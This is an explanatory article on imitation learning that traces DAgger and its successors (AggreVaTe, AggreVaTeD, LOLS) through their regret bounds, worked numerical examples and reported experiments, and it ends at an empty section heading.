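# DAgger and its successors: imitation learning that collects expert labels on the states the learner reaches

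## Why copied behaviour drifts, and the loop meant to correct it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by copying an expert, usually a person but sometimes another program. Engineers use it for tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as rules. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes it as both the earliest and the currently most popular family of methods for training robots with machine learning. In its simplest form, the learner studies only recordings of an expert. It therefore sees only the situations that experts get into, and its own small mistakes soon lead it into others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to fix this problem. DAgger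 lets the partly trained learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains the learner again.

### A car that learns from recordings

Suppose a person drives along a road for an hour while a computer records each camera image and the steering angle the driver chose at that moment. The driver is the expert, or teacher, which means the person, program or model whose actions the learner should copy. An ordinary supervised learning method then fits a policy to the recorded pairs. A policy is a rule that maps what the learner observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and here it maps an image to a steering angle. Training only on the expert's demonstrations, without asking the expert anything further, is called behaviour cloning.

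Each time the policy drives the car, it produces a rollout, which is a sequence of states (the car's successive situations) and actions. The number of steps in a rollout is the horizon, T. A car that picks a new steering angle five times a second has a horizon of 300 for a one-minute drive. The policy's visited state distribution describes how often each state comes up over many rollouts. The expert has one too, and for a competent driver it consists mostly of views from the middle of the lane.

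The cloned policy will not reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. It learned from a finite sample, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists noisy sensors, delayed controls and chance in how the world responds as further causes of error. So at some point the car sits a little too far to the right, and the camera shows a view that is rare in the recordings. This difference between the states in the training data and the states met in use is called covariate shift. Because the policy has seen few examples of such views, it is more likely to err again, which takes the car closer to the verge and to even rarer views. The resulting growth of the total error over a rollout is called compounding error.

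Pomerleau encountered this problem with ALVINN, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units that learned to steer a converted Chevy van from 30-by-32-pixel images after watching a person drive for about five minutes. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he noted that a person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows the network how to get back there. He therefore used software to shift and rotate each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model calculated the angle that would bring the van back towards the point the driver had been heading for. The network then drove the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. This method works when the designer knows beforehand what the errors will look like and has a formula for the right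 response, as with sideways displacement on a road, but many tasks meet neither condition.

Recording more of the same driving does little to correct the drift. The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* examines the usual explanations for why a cloned policy soon left the road in a video-game version of the steering task. A linear policy was rich enough for the task. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the cause, and a very large set of recordings did not help. The held-out recordings also came from the expert, so a good score on them is no evidence of how the policy steers at the edge of the road. There are too many possible images to collect them all, and perhaps no policy of the chosen kind could handle every one.

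### What one mistake costs

A learner's expected loss depends heavily on whether it can recover from errors. Suppose a learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step while it is on the expert's path. If it never returns after its first error, it incurs a loss of 1 at that step and at every later one. The probability that it has left the path by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over 100 steps gives an expected loss of about 37. If it instead returned after one step, each error would add a loss of 1, and the expected total would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. Both learners agree with the expert 99 per cent of the time on the expert's own states, so a test on recordings could not distinguish them.

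| Error rate per step (ε) | Horizon (T) | Cost if it never recovers | Cost if it recovers after one step | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the drive almost quadruples the total loss if the learner never recovers from a mistake, but only doubles it if the learner does recover.

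The last column is the classical worst-case bound for behaviour cloning, which Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a year before DAgger. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let J(π) be the expected total cost of a rollout under policy π, and let π* be the expert's policy. If π disagrees with the expert with probability ε, on average over the expert's visited state distribution, then

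J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the expected number of errors, which is Tε over a drive of T steps along the expert's path. The other comes from the fact that each error can ruin the rest of the drive, which is at most T steps.

Errors late in the drive affect fewer steps than early ones. For a constant error rate, *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), therefore gets εT(T − 1)/2, about half the bound. The total reaches the full T²ε when all the errors come at the start. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the cloned policy's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. Such a policy fails immediately with probability εT, in which case it incurs the maximum cost of T, and otherwise does as well as the expert. Improving the bound therefore requires further assumptions about the task. The bound can also be uninformative, as in the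 table's first row, where it is 100, the highest cost any policy could incur over 100 steps.

An older example, due to Matti Kääriäinen, concerns a program that labels a sequence one item at a time, using its previous label as a clue. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, give the result. A classifier that learned with correct previous labels, to an error rate of ε, can make

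T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

mistakes on average once it has to rely on its own. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100 this is about 29, where one might have hoped for 1. The formula describes a wrong label that carries forward until a second error happens to cancel the first, so that on a long sequence the labels end up no better than coin tosses.

Fortunately, the driver in the car example knows how to get back from the verge. The recovery cost, written μ, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On a wide, quiet road, μ is small even if the cloned policy never recovers, because the driver can steer back but the recordings don't show it. On a cliff road, μ is large, and asking the expert what to do is no use once the car has gone over the edge.

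### Earlier attempts

Behaviour cloning minimises a surrogate loss, which measures disagreement with the expert and stands in for the unknown task cost (crashes, for example). It averages this loss over the states the expert visits, but the goal is a low average over the states the learned policy visits. This goal is circular because changing the policy changes those states. Without a model of the car and the road, the only way to find out which states a policy reaches is to run it.

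Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell proposed, breaks the circle by training a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns from the expert's actions at the start of the drive. The car then takes one step under that policy, and the expert's choices in the states it reaches become the training data for the second. Taking two steps under the first two policies produces the data for the third, and so on up to T. Each policy is therefore used on the same distribution of states it was trained on, and later policies can learn to correct earlier ones' mistakes. But the method has to train T policies in order, which means 3,000 for a ten-minute drive at five decisions a second, and the controller isn't complete until the last one is trained.

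Daumé and colleagues had already tried a mixture of policies for structured prediction, where a program builds an output piece by piece, such as the labels of a sentence. Their algorithm, SEARN, starts from a policy that can look up the right answers in the training data and phases it out. In each round, the current policy runs over the training examples. At every state it reaches, SEARN tries each possible action, lets the current policy finish the sequence, and records how much more loss results than with the best action. A new classifier is trained on these differences and added to the mixture. At each decision, a separate random draw selects the new classifier with probability β and the old mixture otherwise. When the look-up policy has almost no share left, SEARN drops it.

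The theorem behind SEARN sets β = 1/T³ and runs for 2T³ ln T rounds, or about nine million for T = 100. Daumé and colleagues called these settings pessimistic and tuned β on held-out data instead. SEARN's need to evaluate each possible action is harder to avoid with a car. Without some approximation, the car must return to each state on the road once for every steering angle.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), also from Ross and Bagnell, needs only the expert's action as a label. It begins with the expert in full control. Round n trains a policy to copy the expert on the states the current mixture visits, then moves a probability of α(1 − α)^(n−1) from the expert to that policy. After n rounds the expert still acts with probability (1 − α)^n. The final step removes the expert and scales up the other policies' probabilities so that they sum to 1. The analysis requires α of order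 1/T² and on the order of T² log T rounds, which is fewer than SEARN needs but still many.

Ross and colleagues objected that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable. The mixture's weights support this objection. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first policy, which is plain behaviour cloning, has the largest weight in the finished mixture, about 11 per cent, while the last policy, trained on the most relevant states, has about 1.5 per cent.

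### The DAgger loop

DAgger mixes the data instead and returns a single ordinary policy. In the algorithm below, N is the number of rounds and D is the growing dataset.

```
D ← empty dataset
learner_1 ← any policy
for i = 1, 2, ..., N:
    driver_i ← at each step, the expert with probability β_i,
               otherwise learner_i
    run driver_i for one or more rollouts of T steps
    D_i ← every state visited, each paired with the expert's action there
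    D ← D together with D_i
    learner_(i+1) ← policy trained on all of D
return the learner_i that does best on validation
```

In the first round, β_1 is usually 1, so the expert chooses every action and learner_1 is never used. D_1 is therefore a set of ordinary demonstrations, and training on it produces learner_2, the behaviour-cloned policy.

From the second round on, the mixing probability β_i sets how often the expert still acts. As Santana explains, the 2011 paper's notation, β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, stands for a random switch between expert and learner at every step, not an average of their actions. If the expert steers left around a tree and the learner steers right, the average goes straight into it. Mixing is used because early policies reach states that a better policy will never see, and labels for those states are largely wasted. Ross and colleagues let β_i shrink geometrically,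 as p^(i−1), or drop to zero straight after the first round. They reported that the second option often works best, and their analysis requires only that the average of the β_i goes to zero.

A geometric schedule keeps the expert involved even after β_i becomes small. With p = 0.5 and T = 100, β_8 is below 0.01, yet the learner drives only about 46 per cent of that round's rollouts entirely alone. Until β_i is well below 1/T, the states in the new data differ slightly from those the learner would reach alone. Mixing also provides only limited safety, because the random switch does not depend on whether the car is in danger.

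The expert labels every state in the rollout with an action, whoever was driving at that step. Labelling the states that the learner's own rollout reached is called relabelling, and it distinguishes DAgger from behaviour cloning. The labels go into the dataset and don't affect the car, which follows driver_i's actions. If the learner drifts towards the verge, it keeps drifting while the expert labels each image "steer left". Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call the approach on-policy because the learner's behaviour determines the inputs, even though the expert supplies the correct actions.

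The loop requires an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action without feeling the car respond. Its advantage is that each round adds labels for the situations where the current policy goes wrong. In the second round, the data include states the cloned policy reaches as it drifts to the right. Once the third policy corrects that drift, it gets further down the road, perhaps to a bend where it fails in a new way, and the next batch of labels covers the bend.

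**Aggregation and retraining.** Each new policy trains on all the data collected so far, using the same supervised method as behaviour cloning. Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting how to drive in the middle of the lane while it learns to handle the verge. Pomerleau similarly worried that a long straight stretch near the end of training would make ALVINN forget how to take curves, so he kept a buffer of 200 varied examples. Aggregation also makes each new batch a smaller share of the total. If every round adds the same amount of data, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total and the hundredth is a hundredth, so Duisterhof and colleagues expect successive policies to differ less and less. This matters because each policy learns from states that earlier policies visited, and those states resemble the ones it will reach only if it behaves much as they did.

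**Selection.** The algorithm returns the policy with the best validation result, because the last policy need not be the best. Validation requires running each candidate and measuring its loss on the states it reaches itself, since a test on held-out demonstrations would bring back the original mismatch. *An Invitation to Imitation* says that taking the final policy is often simplest and good enough in practice, but the guarantee that Ross and colleagues proved need not hold for that policy. They proved that, when the recovery cost is bounded, the extra cost grows in proportion to T for the best policy in the sequence, and for a controller that picks one policy from the sequence at random and keeps to it for the whole rollout.

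## The original proof and what it assumes

Ross and colleagues' proof of DAgger's guarantee combines two arguments. The first is that a policy performs almost as well as the expert if it usually agrees with the expert in the states it reaches itself. The second is that repeatedly collecting expert labels and retraining must eventually produce such a policy, provided that a single policy can do well on all the data collected.

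### Swapping the learner for the expert

Let ε be the probability that a policy π disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states that π visits. Now imagine a drive in which π steers for the first t steps and the expert steers for the rest, and let J_t be its expected total cost. With t = T the learner drives the whole way, and with t = 0 the expert does, so

J(π) − J(π*) = (J_T − J_(T−1)) + ... + (J_2 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_0).

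On a three-step drive, with L for learner and E for expert, this means comparing LLL with LLE, LLE with LEE, and LEE with EEE. Take LLE and LEE. The learner makes the first choice in both drives, so the car is equally likely to be in any given state at step two. The expert makes the last choice in both. The costs can therefore differ only because of the action at step two, and only if the learner and the expert would choose differently there. Such a disagreement adds at most μ, the recovery cost, because the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up all T comparisons gives

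J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε.

With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and μ = 2, the learner makes one wrong choice per drive on average, which adds at most 2 to the total cost. The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning, T²ε, is 100 for the same T and ε.

The quadratic bound comes from taking the same sum in the opposite order, so that the expert drives first and the learner finishes. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) state the identity in both directions in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*. In the reversed order, each disagreement happens in a state that the expert reached, which is where behaviour cloning measures its error. But the learner then has to finish the drive alone, so one disagreement can increase the total loss by as much as T. DAgger's bound requires agreement on less familiar states, but it depends on how well the expert recovers rather than how well the learner does.

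If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, μ is at most 1. It also stays constant as T grows if the expert can return within a few steps to the situations it would have been in anyway. In the theorem, μ depends only on states the learner has some chance of reaching, so a cliff beside a road the car never takes does not raise it.

### Retraining as a game against changing losses

The bound is useful only if training can make ε small on the policy's own states, which change with every retraining. Ross and colleagues handled this with a result from online learning, a branch of machine learning that studies repeated games. In each round, a player commits to a policy, then sees that round's loss function and incurs the loss it assigns to that policy. The loss functions can change arbitrarily between rounds, and an adversary may even choose them. The player's average regret is its average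 loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm brings average regret to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In DAgger, each round of data collection is one round of the game. Suppose for now that the learner drives alone. The loss function for round i is

ℓ_i(π) = the average surrogate loss of π on the states that learner_i visited.

The player chose learner_i, so the player's loss in that round is learner_i's loss on the states it reaches, which is the ε in the swapping argument. The loss functions depend on the player's choices, which would invalidate an ordinary statistical guarantee for supervised learning. A no-regret guarantee still applies because it holds for any sequence of losses.

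Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy over all N rounds of data, and let γ_N bound the average regret. The average of the learners' losses on their own states is then at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one learner must do as well as the average, so for the best of them

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + μT(ε_N + γ_N).

DAgger retrains on everything collected so far, which means choosing the policy that would have done best over all the earlier rounds. Online learning researchers call this Follow-the-Leader, and it can fail badly. Suppose the policy is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the losses in successive rounds are x/2, −x, x, −x and so on. After the first round the best choice is −1, which incurs a loss of 1 in the second. The total loss is then −x/2, so the best choice becomes +1, which incurs a loss of 1 in the third. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, though it would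 have lost nothing by always choosing 0.

Ross and colleagues rule this out by assuming a strongly convex loss. Such a loss curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, whichever way the policy's parameters change. After n rounds the total loss has at least n times that curvature, so one more round can shift its minimum only by an amount of order 1/n. The leader settles down, and the average regret falls roughly as 1/N. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give the bound

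γ_N ≤ G²(ln N + 1)/(2αN)

for a family of algorithms that includes DAgger, where α is the minimum curvature and G the steepest slope. If both equal 1, this is about 0.028 after 100 rounds and 0.004 after 1,000. In the running example μT is 200, so regret adds up to 5.6 to the cost bound after 100 rounds and 0.8 after 1,000. That is larger than or comparable to the 2 that comes from ε itself.

### The penalty for letting the expert drive

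When the expert takes some of the steps, the learner's loss on the new data is not quite its loss on its own states. The correction depends on how far the mixture's state distribution can be from the learner's. With T steps and mixing probability β_i, the learner drives the whole rollout alone with probability (1 − β_i)^T, in which case the states follow its own distribution exactly. Nothing need be known about the other rollouts. If we measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all states, which gives at most 2 for any pair of distributions, then

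distance ≤ 2(1 − (1 − β_i)^T) ≤ 2Tβ_i.

The simpler expression, 2Tβ_i, improves on the trivial limit of 2 only once β_i drops below 1/T. The proof therefore treats every earlier round as a complete loss. Let n be the number of rounds with β_i above 1/T, and let the surrogate loss be at most 1. The average loss in the guarantee then increases by at most

(2/N) × (n + T × the sum of the later β_i).

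For a schedule that halves β_i each round and T = 100, n is 7 and the later terms contribute about 1.6, so the penalty is about 17/N. Multiplying by μT = 200 gives roughly 3,400/N, so reducing this part of the cost bound to 1 takes about 3,400 rounds. If the expert acts only in the first round, 400 rounds are enough. These figures are worst cases, since they assume that any intervention by the expert makes the whole rollout uninformative. A geometric schedule still loosens the theoretical bound, though this effect disappears as N grows.

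### How many rounds and rollouts

With unlimited data in each round, the extra terms shrink to a constant once N is of order μT, ignoring logarithmic factors. Real training has only m rollouts per round, so the measured loss of each policy differs from its true loss by chance. Ross and colleagues used the fact that each policy is fixed before its rollouts begin. Given everything that happened earlier, the sampling error of each new rollout averages zero, so the errors largely cancel over the whole of training, even though every policy depends on previous data. A standard inequality for such sequences, due to Azuma and Hoeffding, bounds the added loss by

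√(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN))

with probability at least 1 − δ, again for losses of at most 1. To keep the added cost constant, the total number of rollouts mN must be of order μ²T² ln(1/δ).

For T = 100, μ = 2 and 95 per cent confidence, keeping this term's contribution to the cost at 1 takes about 240,000 rollouts, or 24 million expert labels. By comparison, Ross and colleagues used 20 laps in their racing-game experiment, one per round, with about 1,000 decisions per lap. They suggested that a finer analysis using strong convexity might reduce the requirement to order T ln(T/δ) rollouts. Either way, the theorem explains how the cost grows with T but is of little help in deciding how many rollouts to collect.

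The finite-sample version also replaces ε_N with the best policy's loss on the collected data, but it does not predict how low that loss will be. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, similarly notes that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

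Neural networks violate strong convexity because their training loss is not convex in the weights. *An Invitation to Imitation* lists formal results only for kernel machines, Gaussian processes and linear predictors. Its author, Bagnell, who also co-developed DAgger, reports that the method works remarkably well in other settings, and suggests that this is because many learning algorithms are stable enough in practice. That explanation is plausible, but it does not extend the theorem to deep networks.

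Even for linear policies, the loss that counts disagreements with the expert jumps between 0 and 1 and is not convex, so training has to use a convex substitute, smooth or piecewise linear, that lies above it. The ε in the final bound is then the value of this substitute, which can be well above the actual rate of disagreement.

DAgger's guarantee applies to the best policy produced in training or to one drawn at random. A random draw can pick a bad policy even when the average loss is low. If 19 of 20 policies have zero loss on their own states and the other has a loss of 0.2, the average is 0.01, but the draw picks the bad one 5 per cent of the time. Finding the best policy takes further data, because a poor policy can look good on a lucky set of test drives. Cheng and Boots put the resulting error at order 1/m, which more rounds do not reduce. The engineer must therefore either collect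 many rollouts in each round or keep every policy for a large final test. Many engineers instead keep the last policy, whose performance depends on whether the sequence of policies converges.

In the worst case, the recovery cost μ is of order T, and the advantage over the quadratic bound disappears. On the cliff road, with T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound rises from 2 back to about 100. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) acknowledges that requiring the expert to be able to recover from a single wrong step, as its own corrections for covariate shift do, is "often a very strong requirement". A robot carrying a full glass, for instance, may not meet it.

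The comparison of 2 with 100 used ε = 0.01 for both methods, but the two bounds measure error on different states. Behaviour cloning's ε is the error on states from the expert's drives, while DAgger's ε_N is the error of a single policy on all the states that N imperfect policies reached, including the verge and perhaps the ditch. With T = 100 and μ = 2, DAgger has the smaller bound only if ε_N is less than T/μ = 50 times the cloning error. For example, a cloned policy with an error of 0.001 on the expert's states has a bound of 10, which DAgger matches at ε_N = 0.05.

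An allowance of 50 times is often generous when the policy is flexible and the expert is consistent. It is less safe in the misspecified case, where the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, the guarantee is that either the supervised learning problem at some point becomes too hard to solve to the required accuracy, or one of the policies matches the teacher with an error of about Tε over the whole drive. The theorem does not rule out the first outcome. Cheng and Boots constructed a two-step problem in which the equivalent of ε_N can be arbitrarily large even though the policy class contains an optimal policy.

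One way to compare the methods fairly is to count rollouts instead of errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) does this for a finite class Π that contains a deterministic expert. With n rollouts, the classical bound on the extra cost of behaviour cloning is of order T² ln|Π|/n, and the bound for a suitably configured DAgger is of order μT ln|Π|/n. DAgger's advantage is a factor of T/μ, or 50 in the example, and because both bounds are stated in terms of n, the comparison doesn't hide a difference in ε. Both are only upper bounds, however, and the same paper later improves the one for cloning.

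### AggreVaTe: what each action costs

The swapping argument assumes every disagreement does the worst-case harm, μ, and DAgger's training loss gives all disagreements the same weight, so neither distinguishes a slightly late turn from a fatal one. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a policy that drives a car straight off a cliff road. Once the car is over the edge, the expert can recommend nothing better than going straight, so the policy agrees with it perfectly. Over 100 steps this policy disagrees once, for a loss of 0.01. Another policy stays on the road but makes five harmless deviations, for a loss of 0.05, so the surrogate loss on each policy's own states ranks it below the one that went over the cliff.

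Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces the expert's chosen action with an estimate of cost-to-go: the total cost from this point on if the car takes a given action now and the expert drives the rest of the way. It collects each label as follows:

```
pick a random time t between 1 and T
let the current learner drive up to step t
take some exploratory action a at step t
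let the expert drive from step t+1 to the end
record the state, t, a and the total cost from step t onwards
```

As in DAgger, the algorithm adds the new records to all the earlier ones and retrains the learner. A simple version fits a regression that predicts cost-to-go from the state and action, and the policy picks the action with the lowest prediction. On the cliff road, steering off the edge now has a very large cost-to-go in the data.

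AggreVaTe's analysis reuses the swap between learner and expert but keeps the actual cost difference at each step instead of replacing it with μ. After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most Tε_class, where ε_class is the average difference in the expert's cost-to-go between the actions chosen by the best policy in the class and the lowest-cost actions available. Suppose 1 per cent of the learner's choices are wrong and each adds 2 to the cost compared with the best alternative. Then ε_class is 0.02 and the bound is again 2. If most of those mistakes add almost no cost, AggreVaTe's bound falls but DAgger's doesn't change. Cheng and Boots show that DAgger is the special case in which the cost is the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The expert then incurs no cost after taking over, so only the immediate disagreement remains.

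Cost labels also allow the learner to outperform an imperfect expert. If taking an unusual turn and then following the expert's normal driving has a lower total cost than the expert's own choice, the learner can detect this from the data. DAgger's labels contain only the expert's preferred action, so the learner can't use them to make this comparison.

These labels take many more rollouts to collect. A DAgger rollout of 100 steps produces 100 labels, while an AggreVaTe rollout of the same length produces one cost measurement for one action in one state. Measuring five steering angles at 100 states would take 500 rollouts. Someone also has to define and measure the cost, and the expert has to take control of a moving car straight after an exploratory action that may have been a poor choice. The finite-sample bound that Ross and Bagnell derived for the regression version grows with the square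 root of the regression error, so reducing that error a hundredfold improves the bound only tenfold. They suggested using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe to refine it.

In structured prediction, a program with access to the correct labels can often calculate the expert's cost-to-go without running the expert, which removes most of the work. SEARN users had already used this quantity in place of the current policy's cost-to-go as a shortcut, and AggreVaTe's analysis gave a justification for doing so.

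### AggreVaTeD: the same labels for neural networks

Retraining a large network on all past data in every round takes longer and longer. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, replaced the retraining with gradient steps. The final D stands for "differentiable". In each round the current policy produces a batch of rollouts, and the network's weights move in the direction that lowers

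the expert's cost-to-go, averaged over the visited states and the policy's action probabilities.

With a few discrete actions, the gradient is the sum of each action's cost-to-go multiplied by the rate at which that action's probability changes with the weights. The update shifts probability toward actions with lower cost-to-go. Continuous actions can't all be listed, so the method uses the action the policy took and corrects for how likely the policy was to take it. Subtracting the expert's average cost-to-go in each state makes the estimates less noisy. The algorithm discards each batch after the update, so neither the dataset nor the computation per update grows over time.

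Sun and colleagues state that the earlier analysis does not hold for such networks, because the loss is not convex in the weights. They instead report experiments on simulated control tasks, with experts trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error from rewards. With 50 rollouts per update, the best policy found so far beat the expert's score by 25 per cent on balancing a pole on a cart, 5.8 per cent on swinging up a two-link pendulum and 5.4 per cent on a simulated walker. On a one-legged hopper it reached 97 per cent of the expert's score. These are averages over ten random trials for the first two tasks and five for the others. Reporting the best policy so far matches the form of the guarantee, but it hides any later deterioration.

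AggreVaTeD was also tested on parsing handwritten algebra, which means recovering the structure of an equation from images of its symbols. With a recurrent network, it linked 92.4 per cent of symbols correctly, against 83.2 per cent for DAgger and 81.3 per cent for the same recurrent network trained only on the expert's sequences. But the DAgger figure came from an earlier project that used a support vector machine. AggreVaTeD scored 85.1 per cent with a plain feedforward network, so much of its lead over DAgger may come from the recurrent network's memory. The comparison between the two recurrent networks is better evidence, although the reported spread of about 10 points is almost as large as the 11.1-point gap between them.

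The theoretical part of the paper compares cost labels with reinforcement learning. In a binary tree of decisions with costs only at the leaves, one exact cost-to-go query at the root reveals which half of the tree contains the best leaf, so the learner need not explore the other half. Its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of states S, while any reinforcement learning algorithm has regret of at least order √(SN) after N attempts. However, an optimal expert that answered only "left" or "right" would provide the same information in this tree, so the example supports having an expert to ask but provides little evidence on whether to ask for costs or actions.

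### LOLS: when the expert is not worth copying

Cost-to-go is calculated as if the expert will finish the drive, but in use the learner has to finish it. Ross and Bagnell give an example where this difference is disastrous. A short road to the destination runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the short road easily, so its cost-to-go there is low, and AggreVaTe trains the learner to take that road. If no policy in the class can steer accurately enough to stay on it, the learner eventually drives off a cliff, even though the class contains policies that could have driven the longer road.

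They also analysed the reverse arrangement, in which the expert acts until the chosen state and the learner acts from there. The measured costs are ones the learner can achieve, but they come from states it may never reach. The bound contains a term of order T² times the distance between the expert's state distribution and that of the policy the learner is competing with, so it is informative only when those distributions are nearly identical.

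Chang and colleagues studied which policy should choose the actions leading to a state, and which should choose the actions after it, in structured prediction where the available expert may be poor. Their small counterexamples show why the learner should choose the actions leading to the state. In one, the expert chooses them and never visits a certain state, so that state never appears in training. Both first actions look equally good because the expert can finish perfectly after either one. The learner can then fit every training example and still choose the action that leads to the missing state, where it has to guess.

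Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), always uses the learner to reach each state. There it tries every available action, and completes each attempt with the expert with probability β and with the learner otherwise. (This β is unrelated to DAgger's β_i.) The guarantee bounds a weighted sum of the learned policy's extra cost compared with the expert and the amount it could gain by changing one decision at a time. If the expert is good, the policy ends up competitive with it and close to locally optimal, meaning that no single change would help much. If the expert is very bad, the policy may still have obvious room for improvement, but only if it has already beaten the expert by a wide margin.

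The experiments used a parser that works out which word in a sentence depends on which, trained and tested on Wall Street Journal text. The best expert always chose an action leading to the best parse still reachable. The mediocre expert made the obvious choices correctly and the rest arbitrarily, and the bad expert chose any legal action. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the correct parent. The learner always chose the actions that led to the state, and the mixed column uses β = 0.5.

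| Expert | Expert finishes | Mixed (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The column where the expert finishes corresponds closely to AggreVaTe. Letting the expert finish is marginally the best choice with an optimal expert, but it loses 15 points with a bad one, while LOLS loses about one. There is little reason to mix if the expert can be trusted. In a separate task, labelling words with their parts of speech, accuracy was 95.6 per cent when an optimal expert finished, 94.9 per cent with SEARN and 94.1 per cent with LOLS.

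Like SEARN, LOLS has to return to the same state to try every action, which is easy for a parser but not for a car. Reaching local optimality can also take a very long time. Chang and colleagues constructed a problem with T steps and two actions per step in which any algorithm that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2^T updates to reach local optimality from a bad starting point, or about 10^30 for T = 100.

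Later researchers combined the two signals differently. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (2018) shows that a weighted sum of them has the same performance guarantee as LOLS. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) gives theoretical reasons against mixing them, and proposes a version for language models that trains with AggreVaTeD for a set number of iterations and then switches to reinforcement learning.

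## Whether repeated retraining settles down

The 2011 guarantee need not cover the last policy. Whether that policy is safe to keep depends on a feedback loop in which the current policy determines which states the car reaches, those states determine which labels the expert gives, and the labels determine the next policy. If the policy settles, the distribution of states it visits usually settles too, and the training data increasingly resemble the states the car will reach under the last policy.

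Ross and Bagnell suggested in 2014 that the distribution of states the learner visits converges as training goes on. *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction* (2016) also treats convergence as a goal for iterative methods, and attributes DAgger's stability to aggregation. Cheng and Boots showed that aggregation is not always enough to ensure convergence.

### A loop with a single number

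In an invented example, far simpler than real tasks, a policy is a single number w that measures how strongly a car steers to the right. In the states reached under policy w, the expert's answer is always 1 + bw, and the training loss is the squared distance from that answer. Steering further right takes the car to places where the expert would steer less to the right if b is negative, and more to the right if b is positive. A policy agrees with the expert on the states it reaches only if w = 1 + bw, which gives w = 1/(1 − b).

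The table shows the first five policies, starting from w = 0, for a learner that trains only on the latest batch of labels and for one that trains on all batches so far.

| b | Policy that agrees with the expert | Latest batch only | All batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 0, 1, 1.25, 1.375, 1.453 |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.391 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | 0, 1, 1.75, 2.375, 2.922 |

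When b = −1.5, the first batch has the answer 1, so the learner moves to 1. The expert's answer under that policy is −0.5. If the learner uses only the latest batch, it jumps to −0.5, then overshoots in the other direction, and its swings keep growing. A learner that uses both batches moves to their mean, 0.25. The third batch then has the answer 0.625, and the mean of all three answers is 0.375.

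Aggregation works here because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Retraining on only the latest batch multiplies the distance from the agreeing policy by b each time, while retraining on all n batches multiplies it by 1 − (1 − b)/n. For b = −1.5, the latter factor is between −1 and 1 from the second retraining onwards, so the distance shrinks.

For b = 1.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5/n, which is always above 1, so aggregation slows the drift but doesn't stop it. After 100 retrainings, the distance from −2 has grown from 2 to about 23, compared with about 8 × 10^17 when training on the latest batch alone. For b = 0.5, aggregation slows convergence. Ten retrainings on the latest batch bring the policy within 0.002 of the right answer, while the aggregating learner is still 0.35 away because it keeps averaging in labels from its early, poor policies. But this example has no sampling noise,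 and reducing noise is one of the main reasons to keep old data.

The same example shows why low regret is weak evidence of good driving. Suppose b = 1.5 and the steering can only range from −5 to 5. The aggregating learner reaches 5 at the ninth retraining and stays there. The expert's answer in the resulting states is 8.5, so the loss is 12.25 in every later round. Average regret still goes to zero, because no fixed policy does better than 5 on the accumulated data. The policy w = −2 would have had zero loss on its own states, but the learner never collected data there. In the 2011 guarantee, this failure appears as a large ε_N, the loss of the best single policy on all the data collected.

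### The stability condition

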